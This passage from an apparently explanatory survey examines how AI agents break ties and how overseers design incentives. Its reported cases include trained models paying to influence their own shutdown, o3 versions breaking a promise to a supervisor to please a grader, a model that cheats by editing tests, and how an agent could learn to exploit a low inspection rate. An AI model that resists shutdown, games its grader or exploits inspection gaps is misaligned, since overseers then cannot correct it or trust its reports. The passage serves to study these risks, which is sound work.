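|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The models learned to choose run lengths almost perfectly at random, and this partly carried over to the new questions. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent never accepts a loss to influence shutdown, and a trained model that sampled from its answer probabilities would still do so about one time in four. When influencing shutdown involved no loss, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent, as the theory allows. Llama still tended to avoid it, but it did so even when influencing shutdown would have raised its score at every run length.

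Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent perform worse. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses between them with equal odds collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Yet both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure takes the chosen length as given. Thornley and colleagues found that agents trained with their method needed few extra training runs, but that doesn't answer Thorstad's objection about performance. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they avoid that measure because a high score would require a preference for longer runs. Thornley argues that a neutral agent can still be useful in practice, since it maximises expected utility while ignoring the odds of different run lengths. Cullen and colleagues leave testing that claim to future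 work.

The proposal also has part of the upkeep problem. In the online discussion of the paper by Cullen and colleagues, a defender concedes that neutrality by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown, but replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that an agent that wouldn't give anything up to run longer wouldn't do so to hide its actions.

### The Oversight Game

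*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns the decision to wait for a human into a multi-step game. At each step, a trained system proposes an action, and an added control layer decides whether to take it or ask the human. At the same time, the human decides whether to trust the system or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and she oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

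The main guarantee is that if an agent switches from asking to acting at one step without lowering its own value, the switch doesn't lower the human's value either. The theorem uses weak inequalities and therefore covers ties, so an agent that is indifferent between asking and acting does the human no harm by acting. Whenever the human would lose if the agent acted without asking, the agent strictly prefers to ask, so she doesn't depend on it to break ties in her favor.

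Two assumptions produce this result. First, each party's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part that its own policy can't affect. Second, the human's private part doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking, because answering questions is a burden. Suppose the human would lose 3 if the agent acted without asking. Her private part doesn't fall, so the shared part must fall by at least 3. The agent's private part doesn't change, so the agent loses at least 3 too. The agent therefore gains at least as much from asking as the human does, and a mistake that lowers the agent's value by less than δ lowers the human's by less than δ. The inspector had no such protection at a rate of 10.1%.

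The theorem takes the human's behaviour as given, however, and this matters because both parties move at once. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati gave both parties the same reward, with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Leaving other costs aside, if the system proposes an unsafe action and oversight would replace it with a safe one, both parties receive:

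| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, but so is acting and trusting, because the agent loses 0.1 by asking a human who trusts it. The same problem of multiple equilibria arose with teams of agents, and it remains here even though the agent and the human have identical interests. A second theorem shows that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither party can improve on it while keeping the system safe, but the theorem doesn't rule out the unsafe equilibrium. If the human could commit in advance to overseeing dangerous steps, the agent would prefer asking to acting by 49.9.

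In the experiment, the two parties learned to coordinate. The system had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and both parties' rates of intervention fell from about 50% to 28%. The simulated human was designed only to avoid lava and chose at random among safe moves. In a second experiment, on 144 software tasks, a language model played the human, so neither experiment tested how a real person would divide her attention.

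A weak preference is no longer enough if the two parties' interests are less closely aligned. When their values may differ by up to δ, Overman and Bayati's guarantee that the human gains when the agent acts alone holds only if the agent gains more than 2δ by doing so. If each party's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at each step, the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4, which is forty times the cost of asking.

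### Does the leader-follower model fit AI?

The model of an overseer who moves first assumes that she can commit to an oversight scheme, that the agent knows the scheme, and that she knows the agent's payoffs. Each of these assumptions may be false when the agent is an AI system.

Software makes some commitments easier. A developer can have a random number generator select 11% of a system's outputs for review, so no inspector has to decide whether to review each one. But she can also change the program, and she has a reason to once the system complies, because each review then looks like a waste of money. Overman and Bayati model both parties as moving at once, partly because people can't always be available to monitor a system. A developer who can't keep to a published rate is like the inspector without commitment, who got −2 instead of −0.1.

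A system may also learn the scheme from experience instead of being told about it. At an inspection rate of 11%, an agent that cheats loses only 0.1 on average, but each attempt brings either +1 or −9. The agent would have to cheat about 4,000 times before its average loss stood out from chance by two standard errors. At 20%, where the average loss is 1, it would have to cheat only 64 times. A margin that is adequate for an agent that calculates may therefore be far too small for one that learns by trial and error. Some schemes work only if the agent knows too little to exploit them. The reward for random run lengths, for example, works only because the agent can't remember its earlier runs. If it could, it might alternate between short and long ones.

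The agent's payoffs are the hardest part to know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no built-in interests, and that conflict with its designers arises because they can't specify the right reward for every situation. But a trained system may not pursue the reward its developer chose. Thornley and colleagues list two standard worries, that developers reward the wrong behaviour and that a system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. They hope that neutrality about run length is easier to instil than a full set of human values because it is simple. A robust scheme can allow for small errors in the agent's estimated payoffs, but not for an agent that pursues a different goal.

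Thorstad warns against too much pessimism here. One formal argument for shutdown resistance assumes that every goal that fits a system's training is equally likely. Under that assumption, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one, and adding more ways to misbehave makes good behaviour less likely. Thorstad replies that current systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. The equal odds also depend on how one lists the possibilities, as does the neutral client's belief about her translator. This is a good reason to reject the argument, but the overseer still needs to know the payoffs.

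In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the economics of principals and agents to describe what can go wrong when people delegate to AI systems. Kolt also raises a broader doubt about whether the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that are very fast, operate at huge scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Defenders of incentive design can answer part of this doubt. Training rewards can replace pay, and random inspection is meant for overseers who can't check everything. In the inspection game, the same 11% inspection rate deters one violation or a million, as long as the agent expects to lose 9 each time an inspection catches it.

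That condition is harder to meet with an AI system than with a firm. A fine deters the company that runs the system, and inspection contracts for AI services rely on this. The fine deters the system itself only if training has given it an objective that it achieves less well when fined. A fast system can also commit many violations before the first penalty has any effect, and the inspector loses 6 from each one, even if she catches it. With such a system, the overseer may do better to require permission before a dangerous action than to punish it afterwards.

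## How people and AI systems choose between equal options

Whether an indifferent agent will help the overseer, hurt her or ignore her interests is partly an empirical question. Experimenters can test this by giving people or AI systems options with equal payoffs and recording what they choose. But experimenters control only the money or points attached to each option, so the agent may still prefer one option for other reasons.

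### People choosing among guarded doors

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) tested the optimistic assumption with a game about pirates. Three pirates guarded eight doors according to published or observable odds, and each participant chose one door to rob. A participant gained between 1 and 10 points by robbing an unguarded door and lost between 2 and 4 by robbing a guarded one. The screen also showed what the pirates could gain or lose at each door. The 218 participants played 2,960 games. Each participant started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. The eight doors represented the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, where software based on the optimistic assumption was already scheduling patrols.

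In three of the four games, the pirates' optimistic scheme left participants almost exactly indifferent among six or seven doors. In the first game, for example, six doors were each worth about 1.4 points to the participant. If he chose the one the pirates hoped for, they gained 0.39 on average, but with another of the six they lost 4.57. The results below are for participants who saw the exact odds, with 40 in each game.

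| Game | Tied doors | Pirates' payoff at the best tied door | At the worst tied door | Participants who chose the best one | Share if they chose evenly among tied doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.39 | −4.57 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.79 | −4.21 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 7 | −0.21 | −3.16 | 25% | 14.3% |

Altogether, 19 of the 120 choices were for the door the pirates hoped for. Choosing at random among the tied doors, with equal odds for each, would have produced about 18. Under the optimistic assumption, all 120 choices would have been for that door.

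The pessimistic assumption was also inaccurate. In the first game, the pirates averaged −2.19, well above the −4.57 they would have averaged if everyone had chosen the tied door that was worst for them. But they still did worse than the roughly −1.02 they would have averaged if participants had chosen evenly among the tied doors. Spite could explain the difference, but caution is more likely. The tied door that was worst for the pirates was also the least heavily guarded of the six. Another door, outside the tied six, was never guarded and gave the participant a certain 1 point, while the pirates lost 5. A person who disliked getting caught would not have been indifferent among the six tied doors, and would have chosen one of these two doors without considering the pirates' losses.

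### When the robust scheme won and lost

Pita and colleagues compared the optimistic scheme with one that allowed for any choice within 2.5 points of the participant's best, an early version of the robust scheme that Gan and colleagues later analysed. In the first game, this scheme made three doors clearly more attractive than the rest, and the pirates would lose only 0.36 whichever of the three was chosen. Of the participants who knew the exact odds, 70% chose one of these doors. The other 30% gave up about 2.5 points or more, worth at least 37 cents. Even a tolerance of 2.5 points, on a scale from −4 to 10, did not cover everyone.

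A third scheme also allowed for anchoring, a tendency to assume that unfamiliar events are about equally likely. It assumed that participants would think the guards were spread more evenly than they were. This scheme did best in the first game. When participants could see the exact odds, 95% chose one of five doors where the pirates lost 0.30, and the pirates averaged −0.33. Anchoring should have had little effect on people who could see the odds, but Pita and colleagues suggest that participants found complicated odds hard to use.

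Other participants saw zero, five or 20 patrols before choosing. In the first two games combined, the scheme with a fixed allowance for anchoring beat every other scheme by a statistically significant amount whenever participants had seen any patrols. In the third game, however, when participants saw the exact odds, the optimistic scheme averaged −1.5, significantly better than the alternatives in the main experiment. The robust scheme without anchoring had a target of only −1.66, so its protection against mistakes lowered the score more than the mistakes themselves did. A scheme with a different allowance for anchoring later averaged −1.35 with 40 new participants. The fourth game was zero-sum, and there the optimistic scheme and the robust scheme without anchoring were identical.

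These comparisons show which schemes worked against students playing for about $13. They can't isolate the effect of tie-breaking, because each scheme changed the odds at several doors at once, which also changed how risky and confusing the doors were.

### Why people refuse free money

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money is indifferent only when the offer is zero. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often reject larger offers that they consider unfair. Someone who refuses 10 pence out of a pound has a strict preference that the money-only model leaves out, so his refusal isn't evidence for the pessimistic assumption about ties, even though it leaves the proposer with nothing.

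Economists often describe that preference with a formula by Fehr and Schmidt. If a responder gets *x* and the proposer gets a larger amount *y*, the responder values the outcome at

*x* − α(*y* − *x*)

where α is how much he minds being behind. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of α as about 0.6 to 1. With α = 0.6, a responder offered 10 pence values it at 10 − 0.6 × 80 = −38, while refusing leaves both parties with nothing and is worth 0 to him. He is indifferent when his share of the pound is α/(1 + 2α), or between 27 and 33 pence for typical values of α.

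A proposer who thinks only of money assumes that the responder is indifferent to an offer of zero, so she may offer a penny and believe that this is enough to make him prefer to accept. Under this formula, he strictly prefers to refuse. She has to offer about 30 pence before he prefers to accept, and how he breaks a tie matters only around that point. His refusal of a zero offer isn't evidence about tie-breaking either, because he strictly prefers to refuse that too. The formula is incomplete, because people sometimes reject extremely generous offers that they find manipulative, and with typical values it predicts that they would accept.

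Language models also refuse unfair offers, but their refusals are harder to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rejected more offers when steered towards sadness or disgust, as people do when they feel those emotions. The paper adds that these effects may be well represented in the models' training data. A person who refuses gives up money to enforce a norm of fairness, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal lacks that social meaning. A model may be reproducing accounts of a famous experiment from its training data. If so, its answers are a poor guide to how it would treat an overseer in an unfamiliar setting.

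### Language models and interchangeable options

The clearest way to create a tie is to offer the same option several times. *Maya a1* (2026) examines Laya, a model that scores each option on a list instead of writing out an answer. According to a comment in Laya's code, the scores of five identical options differed by as much as 3.59 depending on their place in the list. If the scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax, the most favoured place is about 36 times as likely to be chosen as the least favoured. A plausible cause, given in another comment, is that the training scripts did not shuffle the options by default, so the model could learn to prefer certain places.

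Position also affects choices when the options differ only in name. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models requests that any of five online tools could handle, such as a weather query. They used ten sets of tools with 100 requests each, and ran each request five times with a different tool first each time. They then calculated what share of a model's choices would have to change for it to use all five tools equally, and what share for it to use all five list positions equally. A model that always took the first tool would score 0% on the first measure and 80% on the second.

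| Model | Unevenness across tools | Unevenness across places |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 24.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.1% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.0% | 16.8% |

Position in the list affected the models' choices more when no tool stood out. When one did, several models tended to favour the same one, and the best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request. This preference may be sensible, because a model can't tell that two tools work equally well, and a closer description is some evidence of a better tool. A preference for certain positions can't reflect a judgment about quality, because the researchers rotated the list.

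The order of options may have little effect when a model consistently favours one answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two verdicts on the same question, and listing a verdict first raised its share of the choices by only 2.1 percentage points. In 83% of model-question pairs, the model gave the same verdict all 33 times. But in follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini tended to choose the first option or the last depending on the wording, so a test with one format may not predict what a model does in another.

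*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that when models have to pick between options, they express indifference by choosing based on the options' order. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option had that label. Treating such pairs as ties improved predictions of the model's other choices. This suggests its preferences in those pairs were weak, but not that they were absent. Most cars are worth more than $3,000, so GPT-4o may have slightly preferred the car but answered "A" out of habit even when "A" was the $3,000.

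### When the difference is small

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how AI models choose between nearly equal options by asking them to buy one of eight products in a mock online shop for a typical person. When the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, GPT-4o 25% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 9%. A 10% discount greatly reduced these errors. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

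An overseer who relied on a 1% advantage would have been safe with some of these models and not with others. Newer models made fewer of these mistakes, so the margin she needs may shrink over time. But an upgrade can also change how a model chooses between equal options. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

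When Allouah and colleagues varied prices, ratings and positions at random, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to buy a product in the top row as the same product in a lower row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect of column position varied between models, and telling them to ignore position made no significant difference.

An agent with arbitrary habits can still choose nearly as badly as the pessimist predicts if someone hostile controls what it sees. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to attract AI shoppers, and one rewrite significantly raised the product's sales in a quarter of their experiments. A supplier who wants an overseer's agent to choose a bad option could do the same, or could pay to appear first. Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the decision away from the model. A filter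 selects the tools that can do the job, and a random draw then picks one. This protects the overseer only if the filter removes every option that would harm her.

### Language models exactly at the point of indifference

The model could not see its choice help or harm a second party in any of these shopping and tool experiments. An experiment by Malenfant comes closer to the overseer's problem. It used the lookup game with scripted partners, in which the team succeeded only if the model paid to look up the danger to its partner. Malenfant stated the payoffs in the prompts and varied the model's share of the team's reward. When the lookup cost 0.10, for example, a model that helped also lost the 0.35 it would have earned from its own question, so it gave up 0.45 in total. It was indifferent if its share of the team's reward was exactly 0.45.

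Malenfant recorded how often three models looked up the danger just below, at and just above this point, with 405 decisions in each case.

| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Exactly indifferent | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

An overseer who wants the team to succeed could safely make the optimistic assumption about Claude Opus 4.8 at an exact tie, but that assumption would be almost entirely wrong for Nemotron-3 Ultra. A gain of 0.05 eliminated the difference between the two models. This is the strongest evidence here for breaking ties instead of predicting how an agent will choose when they occur.

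The experiment doesn't show why the models differed. All three answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, so misunderstanding isn't the reason. Nemotron-3 Ultra may have been indifferent to its partner, or it may follow a rule of taking an extra step only when it gains by it. A version of the game in which the helpful option required no extra step could distinguish these explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of all the decisions in which it stood to lose by helping, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger than 0.05, a pattern that no fixed concern for its partner would produce.

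Designers of systems built from language models sometimes adopt a tie rule without testing it. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), one model, the leader, sends signals that guide how another uses its resources. The paper handles ties by assuming either that the second model's reply is deterministic or that it favours the leader. But a deterministic reply may not favour the leader. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly deterministic at the tie, and nearly always unhelpful. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when its contract does. This should be measured in the agent's real work if possible, because deployed agents seldom receive a table of exact payoffs, and a model that does the arithmetic in a game may not do it when it isn't given the numbers.

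### Two policies with the same training reward

Training can produce a different kind of tie. The developer commits to a reward, and training adjusts the system until it earns as much of it as possible. If two policies, or rules of behaviour, earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward doesn't determine which one the system learns. That depends on the details of the training process, not on a choice by the system, and the developer may find out which policy it learned only when it meets a situation where the two differ.

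The standard example comes from experiments published in 2022 by Langosco et al. and Shah et al. They rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, and the agent learned to run to the right.

A developer can break this tie as an inspector does, by adding a few cases that separate the two policies. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, and in one level out of every hundred the developer moves it to where an agent that runs right will miss it. Running right then earns 9.9 points on average and going to the coin earns 10, so training favours the intended policy by 0.1 points.

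Later research examines a tie that may be much harder to break. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study models that may have learned to do whatever they believe will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Such a model behaves exactly like one that pursues the developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, and it earns more when the grader makes a mistake. Extra training cases therefore can't give the intended policy an advantage as long as the reward-seeking model predicts the grader correctly, which puts the developer in the same position as the client whose translator was at best indifferent about being careful.

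### Separating the grader from the user

Højmark and colleagues tested which policy a model had learned by giving it false beliefs in which the grader and someone else had conflicting preferences. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If the first copy used single quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

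This experiment tests a conflict rather than an exact tie. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in a program, so a model with no other information might be indifferent between them, but the documents gave it a reason to prefer each one. The experiment can therefore show whether a model gives more weight to the grader's wishes or the user's, and so which of two policies training has favoured. It can't show what the model would do if the grader and the user were both indifferent, or if the model itself were.

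Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The balance among those three changed much less.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), also describes a test involving honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed, with one favouring honesty and the other finished tasks.

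| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader favoured finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only in the first condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

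To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user's copy leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that copy had learned its role least well. The method also distinguished the original model from a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

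The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways Højmark and colleagues didn't intend, but this would explain the trend only if it affected later versions more than earlier ones. They considered several such explanations, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found none adequate. The tested versions had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often the released o3 would break a promise.
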